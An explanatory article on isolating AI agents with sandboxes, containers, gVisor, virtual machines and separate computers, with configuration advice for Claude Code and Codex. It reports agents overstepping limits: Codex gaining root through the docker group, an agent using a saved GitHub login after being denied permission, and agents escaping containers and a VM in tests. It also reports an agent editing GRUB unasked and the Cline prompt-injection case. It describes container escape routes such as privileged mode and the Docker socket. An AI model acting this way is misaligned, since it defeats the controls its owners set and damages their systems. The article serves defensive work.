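# Isolating AI Systems on Closed Networks and Personal Computers

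## What isolating an AI system means and what it is meant to prevent

Isolating an AI system means restricting which files, devices and network addresses it can reach, so that a mistake or an attack on one side of the barrier does little harm on the other. People mainly isolate agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or use websites. Someone working on a laptop may confine an agent to a single project folder. A company may give it its own computer, or put it on a network with no route to the internet or to the company's production network (the systems and data its live services depend on). Engineers developed these techniques before agents existed, to run programs that they had not written and did not trust. Agents pose the same problem, with the added difficulty that nobody knows in advance which commands an agent will run.

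### How an agent turns text into commands

A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called the harness, which carries out every action on the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model returns a final answer.

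The model proposes actions and the harness executes them, so the damage an agent can do depends on what the harness is allowed to do. Normally, the harness is allowed to do a great deal. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to a rival coding agent, the agent can run any command the user could run, including package managers and system utilities. This is because operating systems grant permissions based on the account a program runs under, which is ordinarily that of the person who started it. Nothing marks a command as having come from a model. If the user's account can open saved passwords, private keys or a customer database, so can the agent, even when its task is to correct the spelling in a manual.

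Many harnesses ask the user for approval before they run anything risky, but this helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day may stop paying attention to what they approve. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's internal attack team, explains a technical weakness as well. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it cannot see or control any further program that the command launches. Limits that the operating system enforces apply to every program in the chain, however it started. This is a reason to enforce limits beneath the harness and use approval prompts as a supplement.

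### Where the model computes and where its commands run

The model usually runs on a remote server. Codex CLI, for example, sends each prompt over the web to a server that runs the model, then runs the resulting commands on the user's machine. A barrier around those commands therefore does not contain the model. The barrier also needs at least one opening, because the agent stops working if it cannot reach its model.

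Each request sent through that opening contains the conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands. In Bolin's example, the agent opens a project's README file, and its next request sends the file's text to the server. Anyone who must keep a document inside the building has to keep it away from such an agent or run the model inside the building too. Codex can use a local model because the user can direct its requests to any server that offers the same interface as OpenAI's.

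The agent's commands can also run remotely. Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs each session in an isolated environment on a cloud server. This protects the files on the user's laptop but puts the project's code on someone else's computer. Judging an installation therefore involves asking separately where the model runs and where the commands run.

### The basic terms

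A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, devices and network addresses the programs inside it can reach. The host is the computer and operating system on which the sandbox runs. The *Sandbox* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has a stricter definition, under which software can access only the system resources it is authorised to use. Products sold with a sandbox often fall short of this because the sandbox contains only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands (those typed at a command line). The agent's file-editing tools and locally installed add-ons run outside it, and the add-ons have the user's full access. Similarly, Codex's sandbox applies to its built-in shell tool, but add-on tools must supply their own safeguards.

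Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox or a closed network. Operators usually control it with an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks everything else. A denylist blocks only the destinations on it, so traffic can still reach any that its author forgot to include.

A closed network has no general route to the internet, though it may have a few controlled connections, such as one to an internal server that holds copies of outside software. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data enters or leaves only by deliberate transfer. Wireless links are easy to overlook, but a computer with its cable unplugged and its Wi-Fi on is not air-gapped. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal, from a mailing list on security rules for web certificates, to add the words "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that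 mentioned only physical connection. An agent that depends on a remote model cannot work on an air-gapped system.

Least privilege is the rule for deciding how much access to permit. NIST's *least privilege* entry requires a system to restrict users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process. The principle has been standard since the 1970s, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program. NCSC New Zealand's *Least Privilege* (2025), a government standard, ties access to "pre-approved functions". A payroll program's functions are fixed, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In practice the operator has to estimate what access the task needs, start with less, and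 add more when a legitimate step fails.

### From the confinement problem to the sandbox

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that the program passes the data to nobody else. His strictest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He judged it "quite impractical", since even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak information. He therefore sorted the possible leaks by the route they take: storage that another program can read later; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to receive; and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into the bill and the covert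 channels. Where enforcing this on a covert channel would take too many resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for limiting how much information can pass.

An agent's requests to a remote model and the finished work it returns are legitimate channels of the same sort. Closing them would make the agent useless, so an operator can only restrict what passes through them. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. This is also true of agents.

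Sandboxes then put confinement to everyday use. NIST's glossary quotes a March 2000 bulletin that gives the Java applet as a widely used example. An applet was a small program that a web page delivered to the visitor's browser, and the browser's sandbox usually kept it away from the visitor's files and network. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of university lecture slides, lists sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers) as forms of isolation under Lampson's problem. Unlike an applet, which could do its job without the visitor's files, a coding agent works on the user's files and often needs to download software, so its sandbox must have openings and somebody must decide on each one. Lampson's note also covers only leaks, while people who isolate agents worry at least as much about what an agent might delete or alter.

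### Four sources of harm

- An honest mistake: the agent misreads its task, or a command has an effect that nobody wanted. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, described how the open-source agent OpenClaw mass-deleted messages from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting, as Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported.
- Prompt injection: an outsider plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows the outsider's instructions. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction to install a package in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding assistant whose developers had an agent process such reports automatically. After the attacker had exploited several further weaknesses, thousands of computers ended up with software that their owners had not agreed to.
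- Malicious software that the agent installs: the instructions are sound, but a downloaded component contains hostile code. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, showed by experiment how easily an attacker could spread such code through ClawHub, a public repository of add-ons for OpenClaw.
- An agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions to finish a task: told to repair a program using test data only, it comes across a password for the live database and uses it. "Knowingly" means here that the agent's own output takes account of the restriction, and implies nothing about consciousness. Agents that hacked systems without human supervision made headlines in 2026, as PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) notes.

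Isolation limits the damage from all four, though unevenly, because a barrier blocks a forbidden command whatever the reason behind it. A mistake can still destroy everything inside the barrier, as well as anything outside it that the agent has permission to change. For example, a sandbox around OpenClaw would not have saved Yue's messages if it still let the agent manage the inbox, which was its job. A credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have saved them.

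File and network barriers depend on each other to protect against prompt injection. According to Anthropic, without the network barrier, an agent influenced by an attacker could send private keys to the attacker, and without the file barrier, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access. Simon Willison, a software developer cited by Krebs on Security, identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, and isolation can remove the first or the last. Anthropic claims that its sandbox leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". That seems too strong, because the injected instructions can still damage the files the agent is working on, and those files may later leave the sandbox as finished work.

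Malicious software tests the barrier itself more severely, since its author may have written it to attack the sandbox. An agent that exceeds its instructions tests the barrier through repeated attempts. When a sandbox blocks a command, the harness returns the error to the model as the command's output, and the model proposes something else. Users usually want this, since an agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use. But the agent loop has no step that distinguishes a broken tool from a deliberate prohibition. Codex inserts a message into the prompt that describes the sandbox's permissions, which may influence what the model proposes but does not enforce those permissions.

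Isolation therefore limits the damage an agent can do but does not change what it tries to do. Training and instructions are meant to change that, though Yue's experience shows that relying on instructions alone is risky.

### The order of work

It is better to identify what could be lost before choosing a sandbox product, because the same product may be enough for one project and useless for another.

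1. List what must be protected: files, credentials, attached devices and their settings, and live services. Mark whatever nobody could restore. Anthropic points out that Claude Code's snapshots can reverse edits to files, but cannot reverse actions on remote databases or deployments.
2. Choose a barrier to match. The options run from a sandbox around single processes, through containers and virtual machines, to a separate computer.
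3. Grant the least access. NVIDIA recommends starting with a simple or empty set of credentials and adding only what the current task requires, preferably as tokens that expire soon and that the agent cannot read directly.
4. Control what comes out. This means an allowlist for egress, and also a check on the files and code that the agent produces, because someone will later open or run them outside the sandbox with full rights.
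5. Test the barrier from the inside by having the agent attempt harmless actions that the barrier ought to refuse. An enabled setting proves little. Claude Code, unless its user configures it otherwise, runs commands with no sandbox at all when a component that the sandbox needs is missing.
6. Watch the system in use, refused commands above all, since a run of refusals may be the only outward sign of an injection or of an agent working its way around a restriction. NVIDIA also advises destroying and rebuilding the sandbox regularly, because old credentials and code pile up in it and make a later break-in more rewarding.

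## Choosing the kind of barrier: process sandbox, container, virtual machine or separate computer

Once the list of what to protect exists, choosing a barrier mostly means deciding how much the agent's programs may share with the host. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file, start another program or send network traffic only through a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The kernel has unlimited access to the machine, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can usually take over the whole computer.

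*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a Mac sandbox of the same name, sorts agent sandboxes by this criterion. Most sandboxes on the market share the host's kernel. Others give the agent its own kernel inside a virtual machine, and a few rely on a programming language's runtime, which suits short pieces of code better than an agent that needs a full command line. The options below are ordered from weakest to strongest, but the order is only rough because a badly configured strong barrier protects less than a well configured weak one.

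### A separate user account

The easiest barrier to set up is a second account on the same computer, used only by the agent. The kernel stores an owner and permissions for every file, and it blocks programs running under the agent's account from opening the main user's private files. NVIDIA recommends running agents as their own user where possible, in addition to a sandbox. Scott Logic, a software consultancy that reviewed the options in July 2026, reports that Anthropic's experimental sandbox-runtime also uses a separate local account.

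An agent's programs running under a separate account can still read files that the system leaves open to all accounts, use the network freely and contact any service on the machine. A flaw in the kernel, or in any program that runs with administrator rights, can give them control of the whole computer. A separate account is therefore useful as an extra layer under another barrier, but it provides rather weak protection on its own.

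### Process sandboxes

The kernel can also enforce rules on a single process and everything it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt does this, and users apply it with the `sandbox-exec` command. A policy lists what the program may do, and the kernel blocks everything else.

Linux has several smaller mechanisms that tools combine. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system, so a program cannot open a folder that is missing from its view. Seccomp filters system calls, so the kernel refuses some kinds of request. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that sets up namespaces before it starts a program. Landlock, a newer feature, lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself to listed folders and network ports.

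The sandbox described in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce every rule fixed before the agent's command starts, such as which folders it may write to. Some decisions have to wait until the command runs. For example, Landlock can limit a program to one network port but not to one website, so when a rule names a website, the kernel pauses the request while a supervising program outside the sandbox checks the destination. The supervisor then makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address, because the sandboxed program could otherwise swap in a different address after the check. Wang and Zheng tested ten cases, including reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to an unlisted host, and the sandbox followed the policy in all ten.

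A process sandbox is fast. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to each command and did not measurably slow down Redis, a database that programmers often use for speed tests. Wang and Zheng reported a delay of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap. A process sandbox is also fairly easy to set up, because the agent can use the compilers and other tools already on the machine. The exception is Windows, where Scott Logic found that process sandboxes did not appear to work out of the box and that Microsoft had not yet settled on a method.

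The weakness is that the agent's programs still send their system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor, a project that makes a competing kind of sandbox, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filtering reduces the system calls an attacker can try, but the filter has to allow every call the work needs. A sandbox for one small program can be very strict, but an agent may run a compiler, a package manager and a test suite within a minute, so its filter has to allow many calls.

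Wang and Zheng do not dispute this. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities from what Sandlock protects against, and they call a small virtual machine "the right answer" for hostile programs on a machine that several customers share. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines, but thinks the comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat and deserves a study of its own. That seems right. If an agent mistakenly tries to delete the user's photographs, a correct Seatbelt policy blocks it as well as a virtual machine would, but the two differ in how well they protect against an attack on the kernel.

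### Containers

A process sandbox usually starts with the host's files and removes access to some of them. A container uses the same kernel mechanisms, but it starts with an image, which is a packaged copy of a small Linux system's files. It contains none of the host's files unless somebody shares them.

According to Docker's security documentation, each container has its own namespaces, including its own network connections. Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and disk activity a container can use. This stops a runaway program from bringing down the machine, but it does not protect one container's data from other containers. Linux divides an administrator's power into separate permissions called capabilities, and Docker withholds most of them from containers. An administrator inside a container therefore cannot, for instance, load new code into the kernel.

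All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Docker warns that the default capabilities and shared folders may provide incomplete isolation, either alone or combined with a kernel vulnerability. Docker can map the container's administrator to an ordinary account on the host, so that a program that breaks out has few rights there, but this option is off by default.

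macOS does not have a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, as Prasakis notes for several of the container tools he lists. A bug in the kernel the containers share exposes that virtual machine first.

Scott Logic ranks containers above process sandboxes. That ranking fits typical installations, because a container can access only the folders shared with it, while a process sandbox exposes any folder the user forgets to block. Both expose the kernel equally. A strict bubblewrap configuration can be as good as a container, and it doesn't need a background service with administrator rights, as Docker does by default.

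In Wang and Zheng's comparison, a Docker container that runs without administrator rights takes about 300 milliseconds to start. They also found that Redis ran at only about 76% of its normal speed in ordinary Docker. The Redis test sends many tiny requests, so a long compilation may slow down less. Start-up time matters mainly to people who create a new sandbox for every command. Thirty commands a minute would add nine seconds of waiting per minute, while an agent that uses one container for the whole session waits for start-up only once.

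### Settings that cancel the barrier

Most of the ways to ruin a container are conveniences that somebody switched on to make a tool work.

**Privileged mode** gives a container the capabilities that Docker normally withholds and access to the host's devices. The container's administrator then has nearly the same powers as the host's administrator, even though the container still looks separate.

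Docker's command-line tool starts containers by sending requests to a background service, the daemon, through a special file called a socket. People sometimes share, or "mount", this file in an agent's container so that the agent can start other containers, such as a test database. But the daemon normally runs with full administrator rights and will share any folder on the host, or even the entire disk, with a new container. SecureFlag, a security-training company, therefore equates access to the daemon with administrator access to the host.

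By default on Linux, only the administrator and members of the "docker" group can open the Docker socket. Installation guides suggest joining the group to avoid typing a password. Tenable's security checklist item *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon* warns that membership gives full administrator rights and recommends removing every untrusted user from the group.

An agent that runs under a member's account has those rights too. In June 2026, thunderbong opened a discussion of such a case on the programmers' forum Hacker News, titled *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*. Codex was running on an account that could not use sudo, the usual command for obtaining administrator rights, and it got round the restriction through Docker. Several commenters pointed out that Docker's installation guide warns that the docker group "grants root-level privileges".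 Others had installed Docker without understanding the warning, or said that experienced colleagues had.

Docker's rootless mode, in which the daemon runs without administrator rights, would have prevented this. Podman, a similar tool without a daemon, would also have prevented it if run by an ordinary user. Neither solves the whole problem. A rootless daemon still has the rights of the person who started it, so an agent that controls it may be able to reach everything in that person's home folder. An agent that needs to start containers should get its own Docker installation inside a virtual machine.

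Sharing a home folder with a container gives the agent the passwords and private keys saved there, without the agent having to exploit a kernel bug. Virtual machines can share folders too, as Docker's documentation points out, and sharing a home folder with one exposes the same secrets. It is safer to share only the project folder, or to give the agent a copy.

These settings matter more with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent can look for them. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They built 18 container set-ups, each with one known weakness, and told the agent to escape without telling it which weakness was present. Leading models reliably escaped from containers that were privileged, could write to the host's folders, or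 could reach the Docker daemon. The experts who graded these tasks estimated that a specialist would need less than half an hour for them. Many runs cost around a dollar, so a failed attempt is cheap to repeat.

Weaknesses in the kernel and container software were harder to exploit. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, and none of the models originally tested solved anything at the two hardest levels. Within two months of publication, however, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the public benchmark. The researchers had planted every weakness, so the results do not measure how likely escape is from a correctly configured and fully updated container. They show that a container with one of these settings will not hold a capable agent that is trying to escape.

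### A container with an intercepting kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts every system call from the container and handles it in its own code. For example, when a program asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. gVisor's documentation states that no system call passes straight through. The Sentry does make some system calls of its own, but a filter restricts them to a short list, and a separate helper process opens files on its behalf.

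To get past the Sentry, an attacker would therefore need one flaw to take control of it and another in the few host kernel calls it may make. The two kernels share no code, so they are unlikely to have the same bug.

People disagree about how gVisor's isolation compares with a virtual machine's. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks it below that of virtual-machine containers because the host still handles some system calls, and NVIDIA calls gVisor's guarantees "different and potentially weaker". gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine also depends on code in the host, some of it more complicated than a simple system call, so using virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. This argument is good against an ordinary virtual machine with dozens of simulated devices, but has less force against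 the stripped-down kind described below.

gVisor has practical costs as well. Wang and Zheng give a start-up time of about 200 milliseconds. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents for healthcare, it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence 20 to 40% slower. Those agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from the model, so nobody noticed. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files and would feel it more.

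Software can also fail under gVisor if it needs a kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rewritten. One commenter in thunderbong's thread gave up on gVisor after finding that it looked up internet addresses differently. However, gVisor does not need a processor that supports virtualisation. Its *Platform Guide* recommends Systrap mode for machines without that support and for use inside a virtual machine, which makes gVisor practical on many rented servers.

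### Virtual machines, small and full-sized

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor, which creates and runs the virtual machine, uses special processor features to keep the guest within its own memory. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a disk write, the processor stops it and passes control to the hypervisor. A companion program on the host then imitates the disk, network card and other devices of a real computer. On Linux, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and the companion program is often QEMU.

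In a virtual machine, a bug in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices, the code that connects the guest to the network, or the processor. A flaw in a simulated device typically exposes whatever the host program that simulates it can reach, while a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, can expose the whole host. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, simulate fewer devices to leave fewer places for such flaws.

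Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote to run customers' code, is the best-known example. According to AWS, its simulated computer has little more than a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button, which resets the machine. It has no graphics and cannot give the guest direct access to a physical device, so a job that needs a graphics card must use something else. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer locks Firecracker into a process sandbox, which should contain an attacker who breaks out of the guest into Firecracker.

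*Tracekit Box*, a system for running agents, runs each job in its own Firecracker virtual machine and connects it to the host only through channels that the host opens. Kata Containers similarly starts each container inside its own lightweight virtual machine, so an organisation can keep its container tools, with some loss of speed.

The small machines are also much cheaper to run:

- Start-up: AWS reports less than 125 milliseconds for a Firecracker machine on one of its large servers. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), a programmer who needed machines on demand found that QEMU took at least 20 seconds or so and Firecracker less than one.
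- Memory: *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the system's design and measurements, gives an overhead of about 3 megabytes for each Firecracker machine and 131 for QEMU. The guest's own system and programs need memory on top of that, which often matters more.
- Disk speed: the same summary names this as Firecracker's weak point at the time.

Memory limits how many virtual machines fit on one computer. Containers share a single kernel, which can reassign unused memory from one container to another, but a virtual machine's memory tends to stay reserved for it. A commenter in the Hacker News thread estimated that a home server with 16 gigabytes could run one or two dozen services in containers and perhaps six or seven in virtual machines. VirtusLab, a software company that compared local sandboxes, says that running virtual machines well also requires snapshots, layered disk images and other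 techniques that most application developers have never needed. Snapshots are worth the effort because an operator can save a clean state, run arbitrary code, and then restore that state, as *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* explains.

In 2026 a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits told an agent to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and it succeeded repeatedly, even after the researcher had updated the software, as Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) recounts. The researcher recommends the following:

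- a virtual machine designed for security with as few features as possible, such as Firecracker
- a version of Linux that issues updates quickly, because slower versions leave known flaws open for an agent to find
- least privilege for network access, credentials and features
- logging and active monitoring
- a limit on how long the agent may run, and a fresh environment each time.

The same agent crashed the host but did not escape when the researcher tried it against Firecracker, though the researcher thinks it might have escaped with more time. This was one tester using an unusually capable model instructed to escape, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent will do while editing a website. It does count against the usual ranking, which treats a full virtual machine as stronger because it is heavier. A small virtual machine is probably better for containing an agent, and a full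 one makes sense when the job needs a desktop or device that the small one lacks.

### A separate computer

On a separate computer, the agent's programs share no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything valuable. Only this option avoids a shared processor, which matters because programs on the same processor can sometimes infer one another's data from its timing and other side effects, a modern form of Lampson's covert channels. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine prevents this by itself, so the host needs its own protections.

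A separate computer can still share a network, storage devices and accounts with the owner's main one. A spare laptop on the home Wi-Fi can reach the router, the printer and any other computer there that accepts connections. A memory stick used on both machines can carry a malicious file between them. If the laptop is logged in to the owner's email, the agent can use that account. One person in thunderbong's thread described an agent in its own virtual machine that lacked permission to upload changes to a project. It searched for another way and found a saved login for the code-hosting site GitHub. The upload failed only because that login was read-only, and running the agent on a separate computer would have made no difference.

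The drawbacks of a separate computer are its price and the time needed to wipe it, since reinstalling an operating system takes far longer than restoring a snapshot. A rented cloud server is cheaper and also keeps the agent away from the owner's files, but it is usually a virtual machine on hardware shared with other customers.

### Three jobs worked through

Suppose somebody wants an agent to improve a small hobby website on a laptop that also holds family photographs, saved passwords and tax records. The website is backed up elsewhere, so only the rest of the laptop needs protecting. The likely dangers are a mistaken command and an injected instruction, which is more likely to tell the agent to look for passwords than to attack the kernel.

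A process sandbox is a sensible choice here on a Mac or Linux. It should cover the whole agent, allow writing only in the project folder, hide the rest of the home folder and restrict the network to an allowlist. The network rule needs checking, because VirtusLab found that most tools of this kind do not isolate the network. On Linux, the owner should also check that the account is not in the docker group. On Windows, a container is more dependable for now.

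A small virtual machine would be safer than a process sandbox, and there is no reason not to use one if it is equally convenient. But people abandon barriers that get in the way, and a process sandbox that stays on is better than a virtual machine that its owner stops using after a week. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The exact figure means little because the sample came mostly from his own contacts and university.

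**Running unknown code.** Suppose the agent has to download a program from a stranger, build it and report whether it works. The stranger may have written the program to attack whatever runs it. The kernel becomes a likely target, so a process sandbox or ordinary container is not enough on its own.

The best fit is a new, small virtual machine for each program. The operator copies the code in, shares no folders and puts no credentials inside. The build may need to download other components, so the network stays open to the listed servers for that stage and closes before the unknown program runs. Afterwards the operator keeps the report and deletes the machine. If the only computer is a rented server that cannot run virtual machines, gVisor with the same restrictions is the next best choice.

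Starting a hundred such jobs a day, at about 125 milliseconds each, would add less than 13 seconds of waiting in total, so speed is not much of a reason to choose the weaker barrier. The main drawback of the stronger barrier is the effort of setting it up the first time.

In a test of a model's hacking ability, the agent has instructions to attack, and the test is useful only if the agent is good at it. Marchand and colleagues therefore run the container that the agent tries to leave inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. Inspect, the institute's testing software, runs outside both. It contacts the model and passes each command into the container, so the container does not need a connection to the model.

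The design is a good starting point, but it needs strengthening for the most capable models. The test excluded escapes from the virtual machine, and after the Trail of Bits result, an operator can no longer assume that an ordinary virtual machine will prevent them. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the goal, two of which used default login details in the virtual machine. The researchers removed those logins and read the transcripts of successful runs to look for other shortcuts.

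The outer layer should therefore be a minimal virtual machine on a dedicated computer. That computer should hold no credentials for other systems and have no route to the production network. The containers in the published benchmark had internet access, which a stricter set-up should remove unless the test needs it. Somebody should watch the run and be able to cut the power, and the operator should rebuild the computer afterwards. This is a lot of work for one test, but the operator is deliberately running the kind of program that they might only encounter by accident in the other two jobs.

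### The options compared

The start-up times for process sandboxes, containers and gVisor come from Wang and Zheng. They report measurements only for their own sandbox and ordinary Docker, so the other times are approximate. None of these barriers restricts network access to chosen sites unless someone configures it to.

| Barrier | What enforces the limit | What it still shares with the host | What a flaw in the shared part exposes | Start-up and running costs | Suitable for |
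|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | File permissions in the kernel | Kernel, network, services, files open to all accounts | The whole computer | Almost none | An extra layer under another barrier |
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock) | Kernel rules for one process and everything it starts | Kernel, permitted files | The whole computer | 5–30 ms; little or no slowdown | Everyday work on a trusted project |
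| Container | Namespaces, control groups, reduced capabilities | Kernel, shared folders | The whole computer and all its containers | About 300 ms; 76% of normal speed in one database test | Trusted projects that already use containers |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A short list of system calls, processor | The whole computer, if an attacker also has a flaw in the Sentry | About 200 ms; file reading 20–40% slower in one system | Unknown code where virtual machines are unavailable |
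| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | Processor features and a hypervisor, with few simulated devices | Hypervisor, those devices, processor | The whole computer, though the jailer may contain a flaw in Firecracker | Firecracker: 100–150 ms and about 3 MB plus the guest's memory | Unknown code |
| Full virtual machine | Processor features and a hypervisor, with many simulated devices | Hypervisor, those devices, processor, often folders | The whole computer | Seconds to about 20 s; about 131 MB plus the guest's memory with QEMU | Jobs that need a desktop or particular devices |
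| Separate computer | Physical separation | Local network, removable media, logged-in accounts | Whatever the network and accounts can reach | Price of the machine; slow to wipe | Hacking tests, with a small virtual machine inside |

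## Confining an AI agent on a personal computer

A coding agent often runs on the computer that its owner uses for everything else. Take a developer whose laptop holds a project folder with the code of a small online shop, the SSH keys that log her in to servers, a browser profile, credentials for a cloud account, and her family photographs. She opens a terminal in the project folder, starts an agent and asks it to fix a bug on the checkout page. Starting it in that folder restricts nothing by itself. The agent's commands run under her account, and unless something confines them they have the following access:

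| On the laptop | What the agent could read | What it could change | What it could send or do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | The code, and any keys in its settings files | Any file, including code she will run later | Upload the code, or use the keys |
| SSH keys | Every private key without a passphrase | Delete the keys or alter the list of servers | Log in to any server that accepts them |
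| Browser profile | History, and often saved logins | Settings and extensions | Act as her on sites where she is logged in |
| Cloud credentials | The access keys | Replace or delete them | Start or delete servers at her expense |
| Family photographs | Every picture | Delete or overwrite them | Upload them |

The agent could also contact other devices on the user's home network. Anthropic points out that a sandbox does not change what the agent sends to the model's provider. Keeping a file from the provider therefore requires stopping the agent from reading it.

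### Folder access

The agent should be able to write only in the project folder. In July 2026, some Codex users lost files because nothing enforced this limit. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), had looked into "a handful of reports" that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. He found that, most commonly, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to change HOME, the variable that programs use to find the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

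On the developer's laptop, this mistake could have deleted everything in the table, because browsers, SSH and cloud tools normally keep their files in the home folder. Codex's usual sandbox would have blocked most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it lets commands write only to the current project and temporary folders. Sottiaux did not say how many sessions ran safely in full-access mode, so nobody can calculate the odds of such a mistake from his statement. The odds may well be low, but the loss is large and using the sandbox has almost no downside.

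Reading has to be restricted separately. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing but by default lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including the folders that hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. The developer can block her home folder with the setting `denyRead` and then reopen the project by listing `.`, meaning "this folder", under `allowRead`. She has to put both settings in the project's settings file, because in her personal settings file the dot would refer to Claude Code's configuration folder and the project would stay blocked. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, avoids this problem because it doesn't use paths.

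Claude Code's sandbox, including its `denyRead` setting, does not cover the agent's own tool for opening files. A `Read` deny rule is better for the SSH keys because it applies to both that tool and shell commands. Codex users can make chosen files unreadable with a permission profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a named set of file and network rules.

Some tasks require access to files or folders outside the project. If the shop's front page should show one of the family photographs, the developer can copy it into the project. If a tool has to write to an outside folder, she can add that folder to the permitted list. Both are much safer than switching off the sandbox because one command failed.

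### Protected configuration files

Some files hold instructions that another program will carry out later. A bad change to one may go unnoticed for days and can do far more damage than the agent could have done directly.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lost the use of a desktop computer to his AI agent, a simple program that let Anthropic's Claude run commands and see their output. According to his post, quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode*, he had asked it only to log in to the desktop from his laptop, because he did not know the desktop's address on his network. When he came back ten minutes later, the agent had logged in, upgraded much of the desktop's software, including the Linux kernel, and edited the settings of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue, but the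 computer would no longer boot.

The developer's laptop has smaller versions of the same problem, several of them inside the project folder, where the agent is allowed to write. Git, the program that records versions of her code, can run scripts called hooks whenever she saves a version. Her code editor reads a settings folder in the project. The agent's own settings, including its permissions, may be in the project too. If a sandboxed command added a line to a hook, the line would run with the developer's full access the next time she saved a version herself.

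Vendors therefore block writing to some files inside folders that are otherwise open. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, Git's hooks and configuration, the editor's settings folders, and the startup files that run whenever someone opens a terminal. Anthropic offers no way to exempt individual files, so the only way to lift the protection is to turn off all file isolation. Codex is stricter and protects its own configuration folders and Git's entire folder. Because Git has to write to that folder to save a version, doing so should require permission to leave the sandbox.

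These lists have gaps. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime tool confines all of Claude Code, not just its commands. On Linux, it sets its list of protected files at startup, so it does not protect the hooks of any project the agent downloads during the session. On a Mac, it avoids this gap by checking each write as it happens. After an unattended run on Linux, the developer should look through any new folders before she works in them. The lists also cannot include ordinary program code, which needs its own check because she will eventually run it outside the sandbox.

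### Network allowlist

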